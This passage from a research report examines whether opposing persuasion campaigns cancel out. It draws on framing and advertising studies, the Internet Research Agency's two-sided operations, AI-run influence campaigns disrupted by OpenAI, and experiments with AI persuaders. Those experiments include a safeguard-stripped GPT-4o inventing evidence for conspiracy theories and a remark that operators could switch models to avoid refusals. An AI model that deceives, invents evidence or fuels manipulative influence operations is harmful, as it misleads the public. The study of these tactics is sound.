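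Opposed frames can cancel out in this way and still leave people divided. If 85 percent support a yes-or-no question after a one-sided campaign for free speech, the variance is 0.13. If both frames together left support at 65 percent, say, the variance would be 0.23. The public would be more evenly split, and people's answers would follow their values more closely.

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested frames of unequal strength. Adults and students gave their opinions on two issues, a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's request to hold a rally. Beforehand, the researchers had asked other people to rate possible arguments, so they knew which ones most people found convincing. These were the frames for urban growth:

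| Position | Strong frame | Weak frame |
|---|---|---|
| For limits | They preserve open space | They build stronger communities |
| Against limits | They impose economic costs | Voters know too little to decide such a complicated matter |

Participants read different combinations of frames, sometimes with one repeated, and then rated their support on a seven-point scale. A control group read no frames. A strong frame alone moved opinion toward the side it favored, while a weak one usually had little effect. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly offset each other, so average opinion stayed close to the control group's.

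A weak frame could backfire when it faced a strong one, moving opinion further toward the strong frame's side than the strong frame did alone. Chong and Druckman argue that competition prompts people to compare the arguments, and that a poor argument makes the opposing one look better. In the geometric model, by contrast, people recoil from a message because they already disagree with it.

The quality of a frame also mattered more than how often people saw it. In the voter model, by contrast, one side gains influence by adding agents that repeat its opinion. If Chong and Druckman's result carries over to swarms, a small swarm with a good argument could beat a large one with a bad argument, and the large one might even help its rival. But swarms can test many arguments before settling on one, so both sides may end up with strong frames, which offset each other.

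Later experiments support the main result. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, combined the results of many framing experiments and found medium-sized effects on political attitudes overall, but small effects in studies where frames competed. Effects on behaviour were negligible.

### Which side speaks last

Participants in the 2007 experiments saw both sides at once. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman varied the timing in two experiments, one on the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, and the other on urban growth. Opposing messages again neutralized each other when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

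Suppose each campaign's message moves average opinion 8 points toward its side, and the effect halves every week. If both campaigns speak on the same day, the average doesn't move. If one speaks two weeks before a vote and the other speaks the night before, the first has 2 points left and the second has all 8, so the later campaign leads by 6 points despite equal effort. Two swarms that post constantly would have few chances to gain this advantage, unless one of them saved its budget for the final days.

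People who evaluated each message as they read it responded in the opposite way. They formed more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read first. An early campaign could therefore keep an advantage with this group even as its effect on everyone else faded.

### Party labels

Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, added party endorsements to competing arguments. Participants read strong or weak arguments about offshore drilling or an immigration bill. Some also learned which party supported which side, and whether the parties were far apart or fairly close on the issue.

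When participants heard that the parties' positions were close, a strong argument persuaded them more than a weak one, whichever party endorsed it. When they heard that the positions were far apart, they followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and they felt more confident in the opinions they formed. Two opposing campaigns that repeatedly remind people how far apart the parties are could therefore widen the gap between the parties' supporters without changing the average opinion.

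A larger and more recent experiment suggests a different mechanism, in which people add opposing influences together. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, showed 4,531 Americans arguments on 24 policy issues. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position often influenced people more than the argument did, but the argument was about as persuasive whether or not people had been told that position.

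One experiment told people how far apart the parties were and the other told them where a leader stood, but the difference in their results still matters for competing swarms. If party labels make people ignore arguments, two partisan swarms will mainly divide the public along party lines. If people weigh both arguments and labels, a swarm could still win over some of the other party's supporters, even while their leader argues against it.

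### Advertising at the edge of a television market

In an election, both campaigns run for months, and people are free to ignore them. Their effects are hard to measure because campaigns advertise most where they expect a close race, and more people vote in close races anyway.

Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, dealt with this by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets. Campaigns buy advertising for a whole market, and the counties on its border usually have too small a share of its population to influence that decision much. Fayette and Shelby, for example, are rural Illinois counties with similar populations and incomes. In the 60 days before the 2008 election, stations in Shelby's market aired fewer than twenty presidential ads. Stations in Fayette's market aired thousands, partly because they also served voters in Missouri,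 where the race was close.

In the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, the total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but the gap between the two sides' advertising affected the result. When the average adult saw about 22 more ads for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin grew by about half a percentage point. Each side's ads helped its own candidate and hurt the opponent, so equal amounts of advertising largely offset each other.

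*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) extended the comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. The table shows how many ads each side aired in the average county's market during the last two months of the campaign, and how much a lead of 100 ads added to a party's share of the two-party vote. Each range gives the estimates from the study's two methods.

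| Office | Democratic ads | Republican ads | Effect of a 100-ad lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 1,579 | 1,171 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Senate | 1,758 | 1,637 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Governor | 1,779 | 1,788 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| House of Representatives | 449 | 375 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| State attorney general | 305 | 296 | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| State treasurer | 88 | 79 | 0.34 to 0.35 |

The two sides advertise in similar amounts on average, except in presidential races. An advertising lead has the largest effect in races for the offices voters know least about. Few Americans know much about the candidates for state treasurer, so they learn something new from an ad, whereas most already have an opinion of the presidential candidates. A swarm might likewise move opinion more on an obscure local proposal than in a presidential race.

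Evidence from outside the United States is similar. In *The Effects of Political Advertising* (2023), Esteban Casanelles found that a party's street advertising raised its vote share in Spain, where campaigns last two weeks.

### Changed minds or changed turnout

The American studies differ on why advertising works. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared registered voters living within 25 kilometres of a market border. On the side where people saw about 20 more ads in the Democrats' favour, registered Democrats' turnout rose by almost two points relative to registered Republicans'. The ads seemed to bring out one party's supporters and keep some of the other's at home, which would explain why total turnout hardly changed. By their estimate, this change in who voted could account for most or all of the ads' effect on vote shares.

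Sides and colleagues found little sign that advertising changes which party's supporters vote. When they compared border counties, an advertising lead had no detectable effect on the relative turnout of the two parties. Ads for one office also had no consistent effect on races for other offices, whereas ads that brought more Democrats to the polls should have helped every Democrat on the ballot. They concluded that advertising works mainly by persuading people.

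Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) tested the turnout explanation directly in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. For eight months before the 2020 election, an $8.9 million campaign showed social media ads against Donald Trump to randomly chosen voters in five battleground states. Average turnout did not detectably change. It rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump, though the fall alone could not be distinguished from chance. Ads can therefore change who votes, but even this large campaign had only a small effect.

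If ads work through turnout, a campaign can change an election result without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates. Two opposing campaigns that each mobilize their own supporters could then appear to cancel out in the vote count, even if those supporters have also become angrier.

### Extra contact close to an election

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, were more pessimistic about persuasion. They combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and added nine studies of their own on door-to-door canvassing. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800.

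Contact worked better in other settings. It moved votes by an average of 3.2 points in ballot measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to follow, and 4.5 points in primary elections, though the primary estimate is imprecise. Contact months before a general election often had an immediate effect, but the effect did not last.

The clearest example comes from the 2016 Senate race in Ohio. A canvassing organization visited voters in late August and early September and raised their support for its candidate by about 6 points, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Its visits to other voters from late September onward had no detectable effect, even at first.

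The effects of television advertising fade quickly too. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues describe an experiment that began eleven months before the 2006 election for governor of Texas. They randomly varied when an ad campaign started in 18 media markets. Support for the governor, Rick Perry, rose by about 5 points, but the effect had almost vanished within two weeks. AI persuaders have had larger immediate effects in experiments, but a swarm's effects might fade just as fast.

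Kalla and Broockman's near-zero average is consistent with television advertising having a small effect. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that one extra ad changes the vote of only about one to three people in 10,000. The television experiments in Kalla and Broockman's average had margins of error of roughly two to four percentage points, far too wide to detect such an effect.

### What would happen if one side stopped

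These experiments compare people who received a particular visit, letter or ad with people who did not, while both campaigns continued around them. The comparison measures the effect of one more contact, so it can't show whether a side could stop campaigning entirely without losing anything.

Critics of earlier studies had suggested that campaigns look ineffective because opponents immediately answer each other. Kalla and Broockman reject this explanation for their own results because an opponent cannot respond only to the people in the treatment group without knowing who they are. This rules out a direct reply to the extra contact, but people in both groups had still been hearing from both sides.

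In the invented example about attentive and inattentive voters, one more message from party A raises average support by 0.2 points when both parties are already sending 50. A set of experiments as precise as Kalla and Broockman's could not reliably distinguish that effect from zero. But if party B stopped sending messages, average support for A's position would rise by 18 points.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation for their results also implies that withdrawing could hurt the side that does it. They argue that contact fails late in a general election because voters know the candidates' parties and have already heard the competing arguments. If one side withdrew its arguments, conditions would be more like those early in a campaign, when contact does have an effect. But voters would still know the parties, and news coverage would replace some of the missing arguments.

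Advertising data give a rough idea of how much of the vote a side would lose if it stopped advertising while its opponent continued. In races for governor, each side aired nearly 1,800 ads in the average county. The estimates from Sides and colleagues imply that a side that stopped would have lost between 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points of the vote. The same calculation for a presidential race gives less than half a point. Both figures assume that every ad has the same effect, which was approximately true over the range that Sides and colleagues observed.

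Smaller reductions in advertising can matter too. In 2008, the average adult saw about 45 ads for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that if Obama had advertised only as much as McCain, his lead would have shrunk by more than half a million votes. Obama would still have won easily, but a shift of that size could decide a close election.

### Averages and divisions

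Vote shares and average treatment effects show whether campaigns neutralize each other, but not whether people moved apart. Kalla and Broockman tested for one kind of division, whether campaign contact drives people back to their own party, and found no consistent sign of it. They caution that the tests were probably too weak to detect this effect because they measured only a single contact, and that it might build up over many.

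The evidence on spread comes mostly from Zaller's surveys and the experiments with party labels, which compare groups within the public. They suggest that people divide most when they follow politics closely and know which party is behind each message. Swarms that pose as ordinary citizens might hide which party they support, which could make them more persuasive across party lines and less polarizing than swarms that openly campaign for a party.

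## One operator on both sides: the Internet Research Agency and its successors

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose employees posed as Americans on social media. It often ran both sides of a dispute at once, unlike rival election campaigns, which each want to win. The main official account is the US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, whose second volume (2019) covers social media. It puts the agency's costs at about $1.25 million a month and concludes that the Russian government directed and supported its work.

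People wrote the agency's posts, though some automated accounts probably helped spread them, so the agency was not an AI swarm. But its staff kept up fake identities for years and coordinated them toward shared aims, as a swarm's agents would.

### Two audiences, one owner

The agency's ten most active Facebook pages included "Stop A.I." (for "Stop All Invaders"), which opposed illegal immigration, and "Brown Power", which supported immigrants' rights. "Stop A.I." drew nearly 12.5 million likes, shares and other interactions. "Blacktivist", which attacked police brutality, drew almost 11.2 million. According to researchers who analysed the data for the committee, a page first attracted followers with material its audience already liked, such as support for veterans or pride in Black heritage, and then posted things meant to outrage them.

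On Twitter, researchers at Clemson University identified 617 agency accounts that posed as right-wing Americans and about 230 that posed as left-wing ones. The right-wing accounts sent 663,740 tweets and the left-wing ones 405,549.

The best-known case took place in Houston on May 21, 2016. The agency's "Heart of Texas" page, which eventually had more than 250,000 followers, called a protest against the "Islamization of Texas" outside an Islamic centre. Its "United Muslims of America" page, with over 325,000 followers, called a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. Neither set of ads mentioned the other event. The agency spent $200 promoting the two events, and nearly 15,000 people saw the ads, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

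The Texas radio station KUT (2019) reported that a handful of people came to the first event with a "White Lives Matter" banner, and a larger crowd came to oppose them. The two groups shouted at each other while local news crews filmed. John Kelly, who led one of the committee's research teams, compared the tactic to "arming two sides in a civil war".

Facebook found at least 130 events that the agency's pages had promoted, and 62,500 users said they would attend one, though many probably did not. The Mueller report, the Justice Department's account of Russian interference, notes that some of the agency's rallies drew hundreds of people and others few or none. Citing the 2018 criminal indictment of the agency, the Senate Intelligence Committee describes two rallies that the agency organized in New York in November 2016, after the election, one to support Donald Trump and the other titled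 "Trump is NOT my President".

### Inside and against Black Lives Matter

Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, found the agency's accounts by accident. They had already collected tweets from 2016 that mentioned shootings and either Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence, or the rival slogans "Blue Lives Matter" and "All Lives Matter". When Twitter published a list of agency accounts in 2017, they recognized some of the names.

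Researchers mapped who retweeted whom among 22,020 accounts. Almost 92 percent fell into two clusters, a left-leaning one that mostly supported Black Lives Matter and a right-leaning one that mostly opposed it. Of the agency accounts that regularly took part in the conversation, 22 were in the left-leaning cluster and 7 in the right-leaning one. Those on the left typically posed as proud Black Americans or local Black news outlets, and those on the right as white Southern conservatives who liked guns.

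Retweets of agency accounts made up 1,960 of the 58,698 retweets on the map, or about 3 percent. Two of the accounts, @BleepThePolice and @Crystal1Johnson, were among the ten most retweeted in the left-leaning cluster. Six others got no retweets. Arif and colleagues warn against reading much into the ratio of 22 to 7, because both their sample and Twitter's list were incomplete. They did not try to measure whether the accounts influenced anyone.

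The agency's posts very rarely crossed from one cluster to the other. In the earlier calculation with two communities, this kind of separation let equal swarms push people apart. The two clusters already existed when the agency joined them, so it did not have to create the separation.

### Vaccines for and against

Vaccines were a minor topic for the agency. George Washington University's *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018) summarizes a study by David Broniatowski and colleagues, who reviewed more than 250 of the agency's tweets about vaccination and found about as many in favour as against. Under the hashtag #VaccinateUS, 43 percent of the tweets supported vaccines, 38 percent opposed them and 19 percent did neither, according to the medical news site MDedge. The University of Maryland, which took part in the study, gives as examples an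 anti-vaccine tweet that blamed vaccines on the Illuminati and a pro-vaccine tweet that asked parents whether they still treated their children with leaves.

Equal numbers of messages for each side favor the minority view when the public is mostly on one side. In the voter model, two equal groups of committed agents pull a population that starts at 90 percent yes toward an even split. Broniatowski made the related point that most Americans consider vaccines safe, but Twitter gave the impression of a lively debate. The hashtag probably had little effect. Most users seem to have ignored its anti-vaccine messages, and Broniatowski called it "the anatomy of a failed information campaign" in Fortune (2018).

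A larger study complicates the idea of a balanced campaign. Dror Walter, Yotam Ophir and Kathleen Hall Jamieson examined 2.8 million tweets from 2,689 agency accounts and sorted the accounts by the kind of person they imitated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Polarizing Tweets by Russian Trolls on Vaccination Targeted Groups in 2016* reports that 17 percent of the fake Trump supporters mentioned vaccines, and more than half of their vaccine tweets were hostile. Only 2 percent of the fake liberals mentioned vaccines, mostly in neutral or favourable terms. Of the accounts that imitated Black Americans, 11 percent mentioned them, and their tweets leaned slightly against vaccination. A count of all the tweets therefore hides how the message varied by audience.

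The three researchers also suggest a more mundane motive. Tweets about vaccines helped make the fake accounts believable, since a real Trump supporter or liberal would have opinions on many subjects. Some of the agency's two-sidedness may therefore have been a by-product of playing many characters.

### Why pay for both sides

An operator who wants to divide people has good reason to fund both campaigns. Suppose a single operator targets the two communities from the earlier example, with predispositions of +0.5 and −0.5. Each round, the operator can move one community 10 percent of the way toward a message or each of them 5 percent, and everything else stays the same. These numbers are also invented.

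| Operator's choice | First community | Second community | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | +0.36 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Push both communities toward +1 | +0.71 | +0.29 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Push only the first, toward +1 | +0.76 | −0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Push the first toward +1 and the second toward −1 | +0.63 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.39 |

An ordinary campaigner, who wants to move the average, would push everybody in the same direction, which also brings the communities closer together. An operator who wants division would choose the last option, which triples the variance and leaves the average exactly where it would have been with no campaign. Since a successful campaign in this setting leaves the average unchanged, a balance between the two sides' messages doesn't show that they are harmless.

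The last option works only if each community sees only the messages meant for it. Rivals who want to win have a reason to address each other's supporters, but a single operator running both sides can keep the audiences separate and then choose when they meet, as the agency did in Houston.

The agency wanted more than division. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that its activity almost always favoured Trump over Hillary Clinton. Its left-wing accounts tried to weaken Clinton's support on the left, while its right-wing accounts praised Trump and attacked moderate Republicans. The agency thus took both sides on race, religion and immigration while favouring one candidate for president, and counting its left-wing and right-wing accounts would not have revealed that preference. People saw 1,519 of its paid ads before the vote, and only 77 of those named either candidate.

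### Who saw the posts

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the campaign changed opinions by linking survey answers to Twitter feeds. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016, before the parties had chosen their candidates, and again just before the November election. After the election, it asked them how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from every account these users followed and searched them for tweets from the agency.

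Most respondents had at least one agency tweet in their feed over the eight months, which suggests that about 32 million people did nationwide. But 1 percent of the respondents, or about 15 people, received 70 percent of the agency's tweets, and 10 percent received 98 percent. For comparison, the top 1 percent received 24 percent of the posts from news media. Few people sought the agency out. By election day, at least three quarters of its posts reached respondents through retweets by accounts they followed.

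In the last month of the campaign, respondents received an average of about 4 agency tweets a day, though the median respondent received none. They received an average of 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Strong Republicans received about nine times as many agency tweets as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no similar concentration among strong Democrats. The agency's Twitter operation was two-sided but reached mainly one side, and the people it reached most often were already the least likely to vote for Clinton.

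### Whether opinions changed

Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a border wall and tariffs on China, and placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. They also said where they thought Trump and Clinton stood. Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April and late October to see whether they had changed more among people with more of the agency's tweets in their feeds.

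The study found no meaningful relationship. The typical estimate was about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for the perceived distance between the candidates. The study ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 outcomes. The estimated effect on voting was a loss for Trump of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78.

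These limits rule out a large effect but not a small one. The television and canvassing studies found that near-zero effects are normal for political advertising, and most of those effects would be well below 0.2 standard deviations. The top of the voting interval is also about as large as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, though Clinton would have needed to win several other states with wider margins too.

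The study is weaker evidence on polarization than on persuasion. It measures polarization by how far apart respondents believe the two candidates are, not by how far apart voters are or how much they dislike each other. The issue scores run from Clinton's position to Trump's, and the main analysis gives a single estimate for all respondents. If agency tweets had moved Republicans toward Trump and Democrats toward Clinton, those shifts would have partly cancelled out in that estimate. But Republicans received most of the tweets, so a strong effect on them should still have been visible.

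Eady and colleagues list other limits themselves:

- Nobody assigned the tweets at random, so people who received many of them may have differed from the rest in ways that the survey missed.
- A tweet in someone's feed is not necessarily a tweet that they read.
- The researchers relied on Twitter's own list of agency accounts and did not study images or videos.
- They studied only Twitter.

The limit to Twitter matters a great deal, because Twitter accounts for only about a fifth of the interactions with the agency's posts in the Senate committee's figures. Those figures show 187 million interactions on Instagram, about 76 million on Facebook and 72 million on Twitter. A survey of Twitter users also could not detect any effect of the rallies.

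Jamieson, by contrast, argues in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian hackers and trolls together helped to elect Trump. The Twitter study makes it harder to attribute much of that help to the trolls' tweets, but it does not refute her argument, since it did not cover the hacking.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election. An operator that wants division could benefit from that belief even if its posts persuaded nobody.

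### The same tactic with AI

At least two more recent operations used AI to write for both sides. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, which the company named "Uncle Spam" and traced to China. The users generated comments for and against US tariffs, often writing both sides in the same session, and posted them on X and Bluesky under invented names. They also made logos for fictitious groups of American veterans who criticized the government, and asked the model when to post to reach the largest audience. OpenAI thinks they probably wanted to exploit existing divisions rather than promote an ideology.

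Most of the operation's posts on X received few or no likes. OpenAI rated the operation 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

The second operation, "Sneer Review", also probably came from China. Its users generated comments praising or criticizing the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and posted them on TikTok and X. Typically, one account would start a thread and others would reply, which made the discussion look genuine. Some comments in favour of the closure argued that it was necessary because tariffs had caused so much hardship, so even the praise included criticism of American policy. Both sides could therefore serve the same purpose, as with the Russian agency's left-wing accounts.

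Sneer Review's main account on X typically got around 10,000 views per tweet, and two of its TikTok videos got 25,000 likes between them. OpenAI treats these figures with caution because the operation wrote many of the visible comments itself, and some of the likes and views may have been fake too.

In both cases people prompted the model and distributed the results, so these were not the autonomous swarms that some researchers forecast. The AI mainly saved labour, so a single user could argue both sides of the tariff question in one sitting.

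Other recent operations took one side. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and "No Bell", which praised Russia and criticized Ukraine and its allies on African news sites. OpenAI gave both a rating of 4, at the low end, because real news outlets published some of their articles, though their social media posts did poorly. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that again posted about tariffs, but this time the comments and cartoons criticized the tariffs.

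In Uncle Spam and Sneer Review, one operator supplied both sides, and OpenAI mentions no rival AI operation on the same issue in those cases or in Trolling Stone and No Bell. None of this amounts to a contest between two AI operations with different owners. Any one company could have trouble seeing such a contest, because the two sides might use different models. OpenAI also describes a Chinese operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts that ran some AI models on its own computers, where no outside provider could watch what it wrote.

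## AI persuaders tested on people

Most of the AI operations that OpenAI uncovered reached few people, so we can learn little from them about how far AI can move opinion. Researchers measure this directly in experiments by asking people their opinion, having them chat with an AI that argues for one side, and then asking again. Almost all of these experiments use one persuader at a time, but they show how persuasive each side of a contest could be and whose opinions it would move.

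### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

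The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
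|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points. If an AI campaign and an opposing human campaign reached the same people and their effects added up, opinion would shift toward the AI campaign's side by the difference between the two effects.

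This lead seems to come from how quickly AI supplies information. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

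A swarm that argues in short comments would lose this advantage. If the results carry over to public threads, each agent would argue about as well as a coached debater. That would still give an operator running thousands of agents a lot of persuasive power.

The fourth experiment tested whether AI can also get people to act. Participants talked with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Participants could give away at most £1, so the result is weak evidence about riskier action such as joining a protest.

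### When AI brings people together and when it drives them apart

In an experiment on the 2024 US election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, Scientific American reports. They ran similar experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in 2025, covers all of these experiments.

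Among the American voters, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points on a 100-point scale and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 when the AI argued for the candidate they opposed, according to Science in Poland. An AI that argued for a voter's own candidate had little effect, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. One reason may be that committed supporters are already near the end of the scale.

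If every voter talked to both AIs and the effects added up, the two camps would move up to 6 points closer together. The average would move by less than a point if the camps were equal in size. The campaigns would roughly cancel out and also reduce polarization.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found larger shifts on a less familiar issue, universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). In one part of their experiment, an AI openly argued against each participant's view in a single conversation. This moved supporters 0.42 standard deviations toward the other side and opponents 0.22, narrowing the gap between the two groups by about 0.64.

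Two other studies measured polarization itself:

- In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own view against an AI that disagreed softened their position and thought better of their opponents. Compared with writing an essay, such dialogues reduced polarization of opinion by 0.43 standard deviations and affective polarization by 0.33.
- Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that AI reduced polarization over the Ukraine war and immigration policy in representative American samples. In the first of two experiments, it fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month.

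AI can also drive people apart if each side's AI talks to different people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. All participants had rated its likelihood of being true between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. The AI argued for the theory with a random half of them, whose belief rose by 13.6 points, and against it with the rest, whose belief fell by 12.1 points.

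Together, the two halves resemble a public split evenly between two equally skilled campaigns. The overall average rose by less than a point, but the two halves ended up about 26 points apart. The published effect sizes imply that the variance in opinion more than doubled, from about 0.05 to 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1, even if opinions within each half stayed as close together as before.

These participants began near the middle, so persuasion in either direction moved them away from it. Most of Lin's and Velez's participants already had a side, and the AI arguing for the opposing side moved them most. As in the earlier model of two communities, the effect on the spread of opinions depends on whom each campaign reaches.

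### Whether the truth has an advantage

Political contests are often about values, but many also involve factual claims. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments as false, so the AI that argued against them was usually right. In most versions of the experiments, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

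| AI | Argued that the theory was true | Argued that it was false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI could lie, the truth had no consistent advantage on average, but it did have one among people who changed their minds drastically. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points toward the AI's side, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it.

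Telling the AI to be accurate cut its effect by roughly two thirds when it argued for the false theory, but left it about as persuasive as before when it argued against the theory. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. It was also less persuasive when it did try. It could still mislead people with true statements by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

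GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them, and it lowered belief in them by 14 points. A swarm operator spreading a false story could avoid this by using a different model.

Telling AIs to be truthful may not affect both sides of an election equally. In Lin's experiments, the AIs that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims (Scientific American), even when they were explicitly told to stay truthful (Nature Asia, 2025).

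The true side had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour of it rose by at most 9 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

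Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking could therefore have the advantage when AIs on both sides compete. In a network, people influence their neighbours only through the opinions they express, so if a campaign's converts stay silent, it would spread less than its effect on their private opinions implies. But the posts in this experiment were never published, and people may be less careful on a real platform.

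### A second AI that corrects the first

For ethical reasons, the researchers debriefed everyone whose AI had promoted a theory. These participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a second AI, which had the first AI's instructions and the full transcript of the first conversation, and rebutted each false claim.

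In the first experiment, the second AI lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, which used standard GPT-4o, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. If the second AI had been only as persuasive as an AI arguing against the theory from the outset, belief in the first experiment would have ended about 1.5 points above its starting level.

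This is the closest these experiments come to a contest in which opposed AIs address the same person in turn, but the contest was uneven. The notice had already discredited the first AI, and the second AI spoke last and could read the first one's instructions. The second AI's task was also to correct false claims from either side. In the fourth experiment, people whose AI had argued against their theory received the same kind of correction, and their belief in the theory stayed lower. A rival swarm would have none of these advantages, so the complete reversal of the false beliefs probably overstates what a counter-campaign could achieve.

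### Two AI advisers at once

Research on supervising AI offers a more even test called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Proponents hope debate will help people check the work of systems that know more than they do.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In another 448, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer.

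The share of correct answers rose from 63 to 70 percent with two advisers and went from 61 to 60 percent with one. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how often people changed their answer.

| Advisers | Right at first, wrong afterwards | Wrong at first, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One, defending the participant's answer | 10% | 19% |
| One, attacking it | 51% | 75% |
| Two, one on each side | 15% | 45% |

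When a single adviser argued for a falsehood, half of the people who had been right abandoned their answer. When a second adviser argued for the truth, only 15 percent did, which is close to the rate when the only adviser agreed with them. Adding an adviser who argued for the falsehood weakened the truthful adviser's influence much less. Two equally skilled persuaders therefore cancelled out only in part, and their net effect favoured the correct answer.

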